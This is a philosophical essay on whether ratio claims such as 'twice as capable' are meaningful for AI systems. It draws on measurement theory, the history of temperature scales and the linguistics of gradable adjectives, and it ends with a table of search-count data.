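# Whether "twice as capable" can be true or false when capability has no agreed scale

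## What "twice as much" requires of a scale

"System A is twice as capable as system B" is a ratio claim, a statement that one thing has some multiple of another's amount of a property. People make ratio claims about height, weight and price every day without confusion. They also make them about intelligence, happiness and the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, none of which has an agreed unit. "Twice" is an arithmetical word, so if the claim about A and B is true, some fact about the two systems has to correspond to multiplying by two, and it isn't obvious which fact that would be.

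If A scores 40 on a test and B scores 20, A's score is twice B's, but A may not be twice as capable. Similarly, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives this temperature example in its survey of measurement theory, the study of when relations among numbers can stand for relations among things. Some relations among test scores correspond to something in the world, while others result only from how someone chose to assign the numbers.

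A measure function assigns each thing a number for how much of a property it has. Inches and centimetres give different measure functions for length, and both fit the facts about rods equally well. A measure function is an admissible scale for a property if it represents the known facts about that property as well as any other measure function does.

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gives an exact definition of a scale. A scale has three parts: a set of things with relations among them (this rod is longer than that one), a system of numbers with its own relations (greater than), and a function that assigns numbers to the things so that the relations match. If two functions both achieve the match, neither is more correct, and the rule that turns one into the other is called an admissible transformation. Suppes and Zinnes conclude that the kind of scale can't be identified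 from the numbers alone. In a table of results, a column reading 10, 20, 40 might hold kilograms, degrees Celsius or ranks with arbitrary gaps between them. To tell which, a reader has to know what relations among the measured things the numbers represent.

### Stevens's scale types

The usual classification of measurement scales comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and ended in disagreement about what "measurement" meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how freely one may change the numbers without losing information. The weakest of the four he listed is the nominal scale, which uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts, so a higher number doesn't mean more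 of anything. The other three scales all bear on the meaning of "twice".

- On an ordinal scale only order is fixed. One may replace every number x by f(x), where f is any increasing function. The hardness of minerals is the classic case, and Stevens placed scales of intelligence here as well. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 carry the same information as 5, 5.1 and 900.
- On an interval scale ratios of differences are fixed, but the zero and the unit are free. One may replace x by ax + b, where a is positive. Celsius becomes Fahrenheit with a = 9/5 and b = 32. Calendar dates work the same way.
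- On a ratio scale the zero is fixed and only the unit is free. One may replace x by ax, where a is positive. Inches become centimetres with a = 2.54. Weight and duration are other examples.

The sets of permitted changes are nested, since every change of the form ax is also of the form ax + b (with b = 0), and every change of the form ax + b with a positive is increasing. So a ratio scale permits the fewest changes and carries the most information. Stevens also suggested classifying an unfamiliar scale by asking which changes to its values would leave them able to serve every purpose they served before. If adding a constant does no harm, it isn't a ratio scale, and if squaring the values does no harm, it isn't even an interval scale.

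Counting uses the most restrictive type of scale. Suppes and Zinnes call it an absolute scale because even the unit is fixed and no change of numbers is permissible. If A solved 40 problems and B solved 20, the claim that A solved twice as many is a true ratio claim about the number of problems solved. Concluding that A is twice as capable requires the further premise that capability is proportional to that number, and the count is not evidence for that premise.

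Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the classification to AI. Training time, energy use and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) all have ratio scales. Leaderboard positions are ordinal. For capability itself, Perrier starts from the relation "is at least as capable as", but doubts that even this always yields a single order, since A may beat B at some tasks and lose to it at others. If we assume for now that it does, the remaining question is how much structure capability has beyond that order.

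### What survives a change of numbers

Two lines of algebra show which comparisons each scale supports. Let x, y, z and w be the numbers a scale assigns to four things, and assume no denominator is zero.

"Twice as much" describes a ratio, so it requires a scale whose zero point is fixed. Changing only the unit multiplies every score by a positive constant a, which preserves ratios because ax / ay = x / y. Moving the zero point also adds a constant b to every score, and (ax + b) / (ay + b) = x / y only if b = 0 or x = y.

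Ratios of differences stay the same when every value x on a scale is replaced by ax + b, because [(ax + b) − (ay + b)] / [(az + b) − (aw + b)] = a(x − y) / a(z − w) = (x − y) / (z − w).

Changing a scale's unit leaves the ratio of two measurements the same, but moving its zero changes that ratio. Ratios of differences stay the same under both changes. Suppes and Zinnes check this with temperatures. Highs of 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit have a ratio of 1.10, but the same highs in Celsius (43.3 and 37.8) have a ratio of 1.15. Readings of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit on three successive days give rises of 19 and 20, a ratio of 0.95, and converting the readings to Celsius gives the same ratio.

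An interval scale does not fix the ratio between two scores. If system A scores 40 and system B scores 20, subtracting 10 from both gives A three times B's score, while adding 180 to both instead gives A 1.1 times B's score. Moving the zero can produce any ratio greater than 1, and on an interval scale no choice of zero is better than another. So if capability has only an interval scale and A is the more capable system, "twice as capable" is no more or less justified than "three times as capable" or "10 percent more capable".

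Differences between scores on an interval scale are in effect on a ratio scale, because the constant b cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Stevens gives the example of time. It is meaningless to call one calendar date twice another, but one period can be twice as long as another. So "improving twice as fast" requires less of a scale than "twice as capable". Suppose C, B and A are successive versions of one system, released a year apart, with scores of 10, 20 and 40. The system gained 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second, so it improved twice as fast in the second year, and that remains true wherever one puts the zero.

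Even an interval scale is a demanding requirement. Somebody has to establish that the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and Stevens thought that psychologists managed this only sometimes. People also often state rates of improvement as percentages. "Thirty percent better every year" multiplies the level by 1.3 each year, so it is a ratio claim and needs a scale with a fixed zero.

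### Three systems, rescored

We can use the same three scores to check whether particular statements stay true after rescoring. The table gives the original scores and three rescorings, all of which keep the systems in the same order.

| Statement | C 10, B 20, A 40 | Times 3: 30, 60, 120 | Plus 100: 110, 120, 140 | Squared: 100, 400, 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ranks above B | true | true | true | true |
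| A has twice as much as B | true | true | false (1.17 times) | false (4 times) |
| The gap from B to A is twice the gap from C to B | true | true | true | false (4 times) |
| The gap from B to A is larger than the gap from C to B | true | true | true | true |
| A exceeds B by the same factor as B exceeds C | true | true | false (1.17 and 1.09) | true (4 and 4) |

A change of truth value matters only if the rescoring was permissible. If the scores were weights, adding 100 would misreport them, and the "false" in that column would be irrelevant. If the scores only rank the systems, every column is as valid as the first.

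The statement in the fourth row, that the second gap is larger, is true in all four columns, but an ordinal scale doesn't support it. Scoring the systems 10, 30 and 40 also preserves their order, and it makes the second gap smaller than the first. Trying a few rescorings can show that a statement depends on the choice of numbers, but proving that it doesn't takes a general argument like the two lines of algebra above.

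Moving the zero makes the statement in the last row false, but squaring the scores leaves it true. Stevens later added a scale type for such cases, the logarithmic interval scale, which allows raising all the numbers to a positive power as well as changing the unit. On such a scale, it can be a fact that two ratios are equal even though there is no fact about how large either is.

Dividing an ordinal score by a quantity measured on a ratio scale doesn't remove its limitations. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, imagines a psychologist who divides people's scores on a new test, which only ranks them, by their ages and conjectures that a lower quotient always goes with a lower IQ. One subject, aged 7, scores 3, and another, aged 12, scores 7, so the quotients are 0.43 and 0.58. If the younger subject has the higher IQ, the conjecture is false.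 Changing the score of 3 to 6 preserves the ranking but raises the first quotient to 0.86, so the pair no longer contradicts the conjecture. Similarly, a ranking can't establish which of two systems offers more capability per dollar unless the higher-ranked one costs no more.

### The test for determinacy

These examples all apply one test. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every admissible scale, determinately false if it is false on every admissible scale, and indeterminate otherwise. Suppes and Zinnes use the same idea to define meaningfulness. They call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under admissible transformations, and meaningless otherwise. "Indeterminate" is the better word for ratio claims about capability, because speakers understand "twice as capable" and sensibly infer from it, for example, that A is more capable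 than B.

A ranking alone can refute a ratio claim such as "A is twice as capable as B", but it can never establish one. The claim is determinately true if A scores 40 and B scores 20 on a ratio scale. On an interval or ordinal scale with A above B, it is indeterminate. If B ranks above A or level with it, the claim is determinately false even when the scale gives only their order, because no scale that uses only positive numbers gives A twice B's number. The restriction to positive numbers matters because −4 is twice −2 but lower.

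Some scales also fall between the standard types. Suppes and Zinnes consider a case in which we know only the order of some things and the order of the gaps between them. Suppose there are three things, the second gap is larger than the first, and the first two things get the numbers 1 and 1.5. The third could then have any number above 2. With 20 or more things, and no gap extreme in relation to the rest, the admissible scales are nearly the same once two of the numbers are set. An exact claim about gaps ("2.0 times as large") may then be indeterminate while a rougher one ("between one and a half and three times as large") is determinately true. The rougher claim is enough for many practical purposes.

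The test applies to whole sentences, including compound ones. Suppes starts from the sentence "the mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶", with no unit stated or implied. Its truth value depends on the unit, whereas "the mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" is true in every unit. Joining an unstable sentence to its own negation with "or" produces a sentence that is true on every scale, although neither half is. By the same reasoning, "either A is twice as capable as B or it isn't" is determinately true on an ordinal scale even when both halves are indeterminate. Suppes disliked this result and preferred a logic with a third truth value, which a compound sentence takes whenever any of its parts does. Philosophers of vagueness have defended other treatments of indeterminacy.

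### Indeterminacy, ignorance and error

Indeterminacy is easy to confuse with not knowing. If nobody has weighed two sealed crates, we don't know whether the left one weighs twice as much as the right one, but the claim is already determinately true or false, because every admissible scale of weight gives the two crates the same ratio. Knowledge of how weights behave in general determines which scales are admissible, and that knowledge doesn't include the weight of every crate. By contrast, someone could watch A and B attempt every task that anyone cares about and keep perfect records. If those records establish only which system ranks higher, "twice as capable" is still indeterminate, and no further measurement would settle it.

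Measurement error is a separate problem from the choice of scale. If A answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points from chance in which questions were chosen. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be about half a point. But if the scale allows adding 100 to everybody's score, the extra questions wouldn't change that. Stevens likewise held that scales of one type can differ widely in precision, and that low precision doesn't change the type. A reported ratio can have both problems, and a narrow error bar addresses only measurement error.

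Indeterminacy is harder to tell from ignorance for the structure of a property than for its individual values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists about measurement hold that at least some properties have a structure that doesn't depend on anyone's methods. Joel Michell, for example, holds that numbers are ratios between quantities, and that people discover these ratios by measuring. A realist could therefore say that capability has a true zero and true ratios that nobody has found yet. Conventionalists answer that sometimes there is nothing to find. Ernst Mach noted in 1896 that different thermometer fluids expand at different and nonlinearly related rates, and argued that until people choose a standard fluid, there is no fact about which temperature intervals are equal.

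The test is neutral because it defines admissible scales by the known facts. So a verdict of "indeterminate" can change if someone discovers more structure, as happened with hardness. Geologists rank minerals on the Mohs scale by which can scratch which, and this gives only an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention the later Brinell, Vickers and Knoop methods, which allow a ratio scale. A new method may not measure the old property, however. The physicist Percy Bridgman held, in the strictest version of his view, that different operations measure different quantities. Replacing a ranking with a ratio scale may therefore make "twice" determinate by changing the quantity being measured.

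### "Twice as tall" in degree semantics

Linguists have reached much the same structure by studying the words. Degree semantics, a leading account of adjectives that allow for more and less, treats "tall" as a measure function that takes a thing to its height. In the version set out in Solt's *Measurement scales in natural language* (2014), a thing is tall to degree d if its height is at least d. "Anna is 3 cm taller than Zoe" then means that Anna's height is at least Zoe's height plus 3 cm, and "The Empire State Building is twice as tall as the Washington Monument" means that the first building's height is at least 2 times the second's. Gobeski's *Factor Phrases* (2019) analyses "twice" as a modifier that takes a degree and returns a degree. Coppock's *Division vs. distributivity* lists multiplying a degree by a number among the operations that semanticists have recognised, alongside comparing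 and adding degrees. Solt matches the constructions to Stevens's types: "taller" needs only an ordinal scale, "695 feet taller" needs an interval scale, and "twice as tall" needs a ratio scale. Not every linguist accepts degrees as basic. On Ewan Klein's rival approach, "tall" sorts the members of a comparison class into the tall, the not tall and those in between, and scales are added later. If the degree account is right, "A is twice as capable as B" means that A's degree of capability is at least 2 times B's. This requires "capable" to have a measure function with a fixed zero, which the grammar can't guarantee.

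## Height and temperature: how some ratios became fixed

An adult of 1.8 m is twice as tall as a child of 0.9 m, and the ratio is the same in feet. Height has a ratio scale because lengths can be concatenated, which means combined in a way that addition can represent. When two rods are laid end to end in a straight line, their combined length is the sum of their individual lengths. Temperature has no operation like this. Physicists instead used a theory of heat engines to give it a ratio scale, which took them two attempts.

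### Laying rods end to end

Suppose we have some rods and no ruler. We can put two rods side by side to see which is longer, and we can lay copies of a short rod end to end beside a longer one. Say rod b is longer than 12 copies of the short rod and shorter than 13, while rod c is between 6 and 7 copies long. Then b is between 12/7 and 13/6 times as long as c (about 1.71 to 2.17). Using a short rod a tenth as long narrows the range. If b is now between 124 and 125 copies long and c between 62 and 63, the ratio is between about 1.97 and 2.02. The length of the short rod affects only the precision, because it cancels out of the ratio.

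Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, list the conditions under which this procedure works. They trace the modern theory, which goes by the name of extensive measurement, to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887 and Otto Hölder in 1901. For rods, the conditions are these:

- Side-by-side comparison works for any two rods and gives a consistent order. For example, when rod a is no shorter than rod b, and b is no shorter than rod c, a is also no shorter than c.
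- It makes no difference which rod comes first, or which rods we join first.
- Adding the same rod to both sides of a comparison never changes the result.
- Two copies of a rod are longer than one.
- Enough copies of even a very short rod will reach past any other rod.
- If a is longer than b, some third rod is short enough that b and the third rod together are still shorter than a.

When all these conditions hold, some function assigns longer rods larger numbers and assigns two rods laid end to end the sum of their separate numbers. Any other function that does both is a multiple of it. If five copies of rod a laid end to end match rod b, then b's number must be five times a's, whatever number a has. Other rescalings break the addition. Rods of 3 and 4 units make one of 7, but squaring the numbers gives 9 and 16, which add up to 25, not 49. Adding 100 to every number fails too, since 103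 and 104 add up to 207, not 107.

### Laying rods at right angles

In *Basic Concepts of Measurement* (1966), the philosopher Brian Ellis described another way of combining rods that meets the same conditions. The second rod starts at the end of the first and runs at a right angle to it, and the combined length is the distance between the two free ends. By Pythagoras's theorem, rods of 3 and 4 units combine to make 5, so the quantity that adds up is length squared (9 + 16 = 25).

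Matching a 2 m rod in this way takes four 1 m rods. Two of them, laid at a right angle, span a diagonal of √2 m. A third, at a right angle to that diagonal, brings the span to √3 m, and a fourth, added the same way, brings it to √4 m, or 2 m. Someone who measured like this would assign the 2 m rod a number four times that of the 1 m rod. This scale would be additive and unique up to its unit, like the ordinary one, and it would rank all rods in the same order. If both scales are admissible, "twice as long" is indeterminate.

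Physical law gives some support to the end-to-end rule. A uniform 2 m rod weighs twice as much as a 1 m rod of the same material, and a beetle walking at a steady speed takes twice as long to cross it. In right-angle numbers, weight and crossing time would increase with the square root of length. A carpenter can also saw the 2 m rod into two pieces that each match the 1 m rod, but can't get four. This is probably the best physical reason for the rule, because it concerns what the rod contains and doesn't depend on which equations are simpler. Simplicity doesn't consistently favour either rule. Anyone can rewrite a law stated in ordinary lengths in right-angle lengths without changing its predictions, and some laws get simpler. For example, gravity is inversely proportional to the square of ordinary distance, but to the right-angle number itself.

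English speakers who call one rope twice as long as another mean that two copies of the shorter rope, laid end to end, would match the longer. Someone who said "four times as long" based on right-angle measurement would be misusing the words or talking about a different quantity. The meaning of "long" is therefore enough to make the English sentence true or false, though it doesn't show that the quantity English speakers picked is more basic than its square. That meaning also depends on a shared practice of combining the things in question, which people have for ropes and rods but not for every property they talk about.

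The remaining possibility is that the choice is only a convention. *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?* (Skow, 2011) describes how a thoroughgoing conventionalist would set up a scale of length. The conventionalist chooses a standard bar and stipulates that a length gets the number n if n copies of the bar, laid end to end, span it. An opponent of conventionalism would say that only the choice of bar is free, because lengths already stand in definite ratios, and laying bars end to end is a reliable way to find them if bars don't change length when moved. But even after we agree to lay bars end to end, some convention remains, because we don't have to represent the operation by addition. We could record 2 to the power of the length, so that bars of 3 and 4 units get the numbers 8 and 16, and multiply these to get 128, the number for a bar of 7 units. Doubling a length would then square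 its number.

A 2 m rod matches two 1 m rods combined end to end and four combined at right angles, and people who use either scale can agree on both facts. Convention determines which fact the word "twice" expresses, and for length that convention is old and nearly universal. So "twice as tall" has a definite meaning, which is based on end-to-end length.

### Whether the ratios are fundamental

Philosophers also disagree about whether ratios are the basic facts about a quantity or follow from something else, and their usual example is mass. Absolutists hold that each object has its own mass, and that the ratio between two objects follows from their masses. Comparativists hold that relations such as "three times as massive as" are basic. Their main argument is that if every mass doubled, doubling the unit would restore all the old numbers, so absolute masses seem unnecessary. Absolutists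 reply that under the usual form of Newton's laws the doubling would have effects, since particles that would otherwise have escaped each other's gravity might collide.

Tricard (2025), in *The squared mass-ratios puzzle for Comparativism*, raises a difficulty about the size of ratios. Suppose we have only the relations between masses, their order, and how they chain together. We might know that C stands to B exactly as B stands to A. Masses of 1, 2 and 4 for A, B and C fit this, but so do 1, 3 and 9, or 1, 4 and 16. Raising every ratio to the same positive power preserves the order and the chaining, so these facts don't settle whether B is two, three or four times as massive as A. On these facts alone, mass would have only Stevens's logarithmic interval scale.

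If two copies of A in one pan of a balance match B in the other, B is twice as massive as A. This test relies on the fact that masses add. Tricard argues that comparativists aren't entitled to use that fact, because it concerns the masses of individual objects. They might try to measure the ratios by collisions instead. If A at 2 m/s and B at 1 m/s meet head-on, stick together and stop, B is twice as massive as A. According to Tricard, this method also assumes that masses add, without stating it. Comparativists may still find a way to build the missing structure into the relations themselves. Both camps accept that a 2 kg weight is twice as massive as a 1 kg weight, but they disagree about what makes it so.

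### Temperature without addition

Mixing two cups of water at 40 °C gives water at 40 °C. Temperature therefore fails a condition that rods meet, which is that two joined end to end are longer than either alone. As a result, we can't measure temperature by mixing copies of a unit and counting them.

Early thermometers got their numbers differently. In the mercury version Skow describes, the maker marks the mercury's height in melting ice as 0 and its height in boiling water as 100, then divides the distance between the marks into equal parts. Ratios between the readings are ratios of distances along the glass tube. Mercury and alcohol thermometers built this way agree at the two marks but not in between, so, as Mach pointed out, people have to choose a standard fluid.

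The zero is arbitrary as well. If one bowl of soup is at 62.1 °C and another at 45 °C, the first number is 1.38 times the second, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 143.8 and 113 degrees, a ratio of about 1.27. Soria-Ruiz (2021), in *Value and Scale*, uses "1.38x as hot" as an example of a phrase that sounds odd until the speaker adds "on the Celsius scale".

Some early theorists thought they could find a true zero. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, explains the method used by William Irvine's followers, who treated heat as a fluid called caloric. They took the total heat in a body to be its heat capacity times its absolute temperature. When ice melts, its capacity rises while its temperature stays the same, so the heat it absorbs should equal the rise in capacity times the absolute temperature. They could therefore calculate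 absolute zero by measuring the absorbed heat and the heat capacities of ice and water. Irvine's answer for ice and water was −900 °F. Results from Lavoisier and Laplace ranged from −600 °C to −14,000 °C, and Dalton's from −4,000 °F to −11,000 °F. With Irvine's zero, the hotter bowl of soup would be 1.03 times as hot as the other. The caloric theory gave "twice as hot" a meaning, but the theory was false, and its users couldn't agree on where zero was.

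### Thomson's two scales

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that didn't depend on mercury, air or any other substance. He based one on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An engine takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and gives heat to a cold body. Carnot had shown that the work a perfect engine gets from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies. Thomson therefore proposed a scale on which a unit of heat passing from a body at T degrees to one at T − 1 degrees would yield the same work, whatever the value of T. For convenience, he kept 0 and 100 at the freezing and boiling points of water.

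This 1848 scale was "absolute" in that it didn't refer to any particular substance, but it had no natural zero. Its zero was the freezing point of water, as on the centigrade scale, and the greatest possible cold lay infinitely far below that. On an air thermometer, the greatest possible cold is at about −273°, where the air would shrink to nothing. So theory had now fixed the ratios of temperature differences, but "twice as hot" was still indeterminate.

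By 1854 James Joule had convinced Thomson that engines convert heat into work, so that a perfect engine gives out less heat than it takes in. Thomson, in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat. Part V. Thermo-electric Currents*, used the two quantities of heat to define a new scale. If a perfect engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, then

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

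Thomson kept 100 degrees between freezing and boiling, and his experiments with Joule put the freezing point at 273.7 (the modern figure is 273.15). With boiling at 373.7, a perfect engine running between the two temperatures would take in 373.7 units of heat for every 273.7 it gave out and turn the other 100 into work. Zero is the cold-side temperature at which a perfect engine would give out no heat.

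The two scales are closely related. On the 1854 scale, the work from a fixed quantity of heat falling through a small interval dT is proportional to dT/T. The 1848 scale makes that work the same for every degree, so one of its degrees covers a wider interval the higher the temperature. Adding up the small steps gives a logarithm. In a note of 1881 to *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*, Thomson wrote the conversion as

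θ = 100 × (log t − log 273) / (log 373 − log 273),

where θ and t are the readings of one and the same temperature on the 1848 and 1854 scales. A logarithm turns ratios into differences. Any doubling on the 1854 scale is therefore an increase of about 222 degrees on the 1848 scale, wherever it starts.

| Scale | Cooler bowl | Hotter bowl | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 45 | 62.1 | 1.38 |
| Fahrenheit | 113 | 143.8 | 1.27 |
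| Thomson 1848 | 48.9 | 65.7 | 1.34 |
| Thomson 1854 (now kelvin) | 318.15 | 335.25 | 1.05 |

Thomson explained the change from the 1848 scale as a matter of convenience, because the older scale disagreed badly with the air thermometers that everyone used. No experiment had refuted it. In the NYU notes' tables, an air-thermometer reading of 200° is about 180° on the 1848 scale, whereas the 1854 scale, counted from the freezing point, stays within about half a degree of the air thermometer up to 300°. The 1854 scale also made the laws of heat shorter to write. If the heat that a perfectly reversible engine exchanges at each temperature is divided by that temperature, with heat given out counted as negative, the results add up to zero. On the 1848 scale, the same law needs an exponential function of each temperature.

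This gave "twice as hot" a definite meaning. A body twice as hot as one at 30 °C is at about 333 °C, while a body at 60 °C is only 1.10 times as hot. A perfect engine running between 333 °C and 30 °C would discard half the heat it took in.

### Whether the theory fixes the ratio

A property that doesn't add when objects are combined can still get a ratio scale from one that does. Temperature gets its scale from heat, which adds because it is energy, and the 1854 definition uses ratios of heat to define ratios of temperature. A proposed unit for the difficulty of AI tests, measured in bits, also relies on theory in this way. But the theory has to support one way of deriving the ratios over others, and Skow argues that thermodynamics barely does.

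His example is a scale that gives each temperature the number −1/T, where T is the temperature in kelvins. The order from colder to hotter stays the same. Physicists calculate a change in entropy, a central quantity in thermodynamics, by dividing each small amount of heat by T and adding up the results. With the new scale they would multiply by the temperature and change the sign, which is no harder. Yet even the ratios between temperature gaps depend on the scale. For bodies at 200, 300 and 600 kelvins, the upper gap is three times the lower one in kelvins, about 1.7 times on the 1848 scale, and equal to it on the −1/T scale.

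The gas laws don't settle the question either. Heating a gas at constant pressure until its volume doubles also doubles its kelvin temperature. Skow points out that this is a fact about numbers on the kelvin scale, so using it to show that the temperature itself has doubled assumes what it is meant to prove. He accepts the simplicity of the equations in kelvins as evidence, but calls it weak.

Skow thinks the strong evidence came later, from statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the behaviour of very many particles. In that theory, 1/T is the rate at which a body's entropy rises with its energy. Entropy depends on the number of microscopic arrangements compatible with the body's overall state. Both entropy and energy have definite ratios, so Skow concludes that temperature does too. This argument is better than any from thermodynamics because it identifies temperature with a particular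 combination of energy and entropy. It still needs the premise that this combination is the right one. The square of T can also be defined from energy and entropy, has equally definite ratios and puts bodies at positive temperatures in the same order. The reason for choosing T over its square is again simplicity, though here that reason is compelling.

Suppose someone in 1800 had called an oven at 333 °C twice as hot as a room at 30 °C. One could argue that the claim was true, although nobody could yet show it, because a perfect engine running between the two would have exchanged heat in the ratio of two to one even then. Perhaps the speaker was referring to temperature, whatever its nature turned out to be, much as people referred to water before they knew its chemistry.

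Chang takes nearly the opposite view. According to the NYU notes, he holds that an abstract concept such as absolute temperature gets its values when people succeed in tying it to physical operations, and that it has no values before then for measurements to approach. Tying absolute temperature to physical operations took decades because nobody can build a perfect engine. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier were still correcting gas thermometers by using the uncorrected temperature to estimate the correction, then repeating the process with the improved reading.

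The history supports Chang about what the words meant and his opponents about the physics. The ratio of heats existed before Thomson's work, but nothing that speakers did or knew in 1800 tied "twice as hot" to it. If physicists had kept the 1848 scale, they could have described every engine correctly, and they would say that the oven is 222 degrees hotter than the room, with no ratio to report. By the test of admissible scales, the claim about the oven was therefore indeterminate from 1800 until the 1854 definition. It is now determinately true as a claim about thermodynamic temperature. Everyday speech has only partly followed, since Soria-Ruiz still classes "hot" with the adjectives that have an interval scale. For the two bowls of soup, "1.38 times as hot" is true of their Celsius readings and false of their thermodynamic temperatures. If the speaker has neither quantity in mind, the claim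 is still indeterminate.

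## "Twice as smart": ratio words with adjectives that have no unit

Height has a ratio scale because lengths add, and temperature got one from a theory of heat. Intelligence has neither basis for a ratio scale, yet English speakers say "twice as smart" as easily as "twice as tall". Solt points out that the two adjectives behave differently with more precise numbers. "The Empire State Building is 2.14 times as tall as the Washington Monument" is an ordinary sentence, and anyone who looks up the heights (1,250 and 555 feet) can correct the figure to 2.25. "Anna is 2.14 times as smart as Zoe" sounds wrong, and nobody would know how to correct the figure.

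Stevens's scale types don't explain why "smart" works with "twice" but not with "2.14 times". A ratio scale supports every ratio and an interval scale supports none, so an adjective should work with both or neither. "Capable" behaves like "smart". If these adjectives have some weaker kind of ratio scale, "twice as capable" could be true or false even though capability has no unit. Otherwise, speakers may be using "twice" loosely, or switching, without saying so, to another quantity that has a unit.

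### Dimensional and evaluative adjectives

The linguist Manfred Bierwisch, in *The Semantics of Gradation* (1989), divided adjectives that allow degrees into two classes. A dimensional adjective such as "tall", "long" or "old" picks out one measurable dimension. An evaluative adjective such as "good", "lazy" or "clever" expresses an assessment and has no standard unit. Bierwisch admitted that the border is blurred, but he found several differences in how the two classes behave:

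- A short person still has some height, but a lazy person need not be industrious to any degree.
- "Hans is taller than Fritz" is true whenever "Fritz is shorter than Hans" is. But "Hans is more intelligent than Fritz" leaves open whether either of them is intelligent, while "Fritz is more stupid than Hans" implies that both are stupid.
- If all the pupils at a school are tall, there must be shorter people elsewhere. They could all be industrious even if nobody anywhere were lazy.
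- "Long" has one opposite, "short". "Clever", "bright" and "shrewd" have "stupid", "idiotic" and "foolish", in no fixed pairs. Prefixes such as "un-" and "in-" hardly ever form the opposite of a dimensional adjective.
- A film can be three times as bad as a book, but "three times as short as the table" is baffling.

"Capable" is evaluative by all of these tests. Its opposites include "incapable", "inept" and "incompetent". Calling B more incapable than A suggests that neither is much good. Every system on the market could be capable even if no incapable system existed. "Three times as incapable" is intelligible. "Capable of" is a different construction, because a system either is or isn't capable of solving a given equation.

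Bierwisch accepted "three times as good", and he thought multiplying degrees of quality was imprecise but meaningful. Yet his theory makes such multiples depend on the comparison class, the group of people or things the speaker has in mind. In that theory, "industrious" starts as a condition that a person either meets or doesn't. Degrees appear only when a speaker orders the members of a comparison class by how strongly they meet the condition, and members who don't meet it get zero.

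Suppose, generously, that an intelligence test measures the gaps between people as well as their order, and that Anna scores 140 and Zoe 120. If smartness begins at 100 in one group, Anna is 40 points above that point and Zoe is 20, so Anna is twice as smart. Among graduate students smartness might begin at 110, which would make Anna three times as smart, although neither woman has changed. The scale for "better" also has to extend below the point where "good" begins, because "Hans is bad, but he is better than Fritz" makes sense. People who agree on a starting point can make a definite claim, but only about distances above that point ("twice as far above 100"), and that requires only an interval scale.

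### Sassoon's completions

Sassoon (2010), in *The degree functions of negative adjectives*, proposes a theory of meaning that predicts where "twice" should sound acceptable. She starts from a context, which is everything a community of speakers knows about the world and its own words. A completion of the context fills in whatever that knowledge leaves open, so that every statement becomes either true or false. Each completion gives every adjective its own measure function. A statement is undetermined if its truth value varies among the completions. This is the same test for determinacy as before, with completions in place of admissible scales.

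In Sassoon's example, an ostrich is 60 inches tall and a chicken is 30 inches tall. In every completion, the measure function for "tall" is additive for things placed end to end and assigns zero to a flat surface. The completions differ only in the unit.

For "short", the function reverses the order by subtracting the height from some constant. Speakers have no convention about what this constant is. When Sassoon asked people which things were "zero short", they had no idea. So the constant varies from one completion to another. Her three sample completions look like this:

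| Completion | "Tall": ostrich | "Tall": chicken | Constant for "short" | "Short": ostrich | "Short": chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | −50 | −20 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 0 | −120 | −60 |
| 3 | 180 | 90 | −10 | −190 | −100 |

The ostrich's number for "tall" is twice the chicken's in all three rows, so "The ostrich is twice as tall as the chicken" is true. For "short", the ratios are 2.5, 2 and 1.9. "The chicken is twice as short as the ostrich" is more natural but also undetermined. In inches, a constant of 90 gives the chicken 60 and the ostrich 30, which makes the sentence true. A constant of 120 gives 90 and 60, and a constant of 70 gives 40 and 10, both of which make it false. The constant cancels out when one number is subtracted from the other, so "thirty inches shorter" is true in every completion.

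Positive adjectives can have an unspecified zero too. Sassoon's example is "warm", since people say "thirty degrees warmer" but not "thirty degrees warm". She also thinks "heavy" and "rich" can work this way. Air and feathers have some weight, but nobody would call them even slightly heavy.

If speakers know only that system A is more capable than system B, the ratio between the two varies among completions as well, and "A is twice as capable as B" is undetermined. Adding a zero to the ranking doesn't fix the ratio, even if capability, unlike shortness, has an obvious zero because a program that never produces any output can't do anything. If that program scores 0, B scores 20 and A scores 40, A has twice B's score. Squaring these scores preserves the zero and the order, but A now has 1,600, four times B's 400. The zero would settle the ratio only if the gaps between systems were already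 fixed.

Sassoon says "twice as short" sounds odd because speakers can neither verify nor falsify it. If the same were true of "twice as smart", it should sound just as odd, but it doesn't. So either "smart" sometimes has an additive measure function, or people mean "twice" figuratively. Sassoon says that "smart" and "happy" both seem to have additive uses, citing how often people write "twice as smart" and "twice as happy". But in a note she calls "twice as happy" a figurative way of saying "much happier".

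### Counting uses of "twice"

Sassoon searched Google for 50 pairs of opposites. For each adjective, she compared the estimated number of results for "twice as ADJ as" with the number for "as ADJ as". Using shares corrects for the fact that some words are simply more common in comparisons. This is a selection from her results:

| Adjective | Results for "twice as … as" | Share of all "as … as" |
|---|---|---|
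| likely | 566,000 | 35.6% |
| fast | 1,440,000 | 7.6% |
| bad | 103,000 | 6.3% |
| tall | 90,500 | 4.8% |
| good | 196,000 | 3.1% |
| old | 75,200 | 1.5% |
| hot | 22,200 | 1.2% |
| smart | 15,500 | 1.2% |
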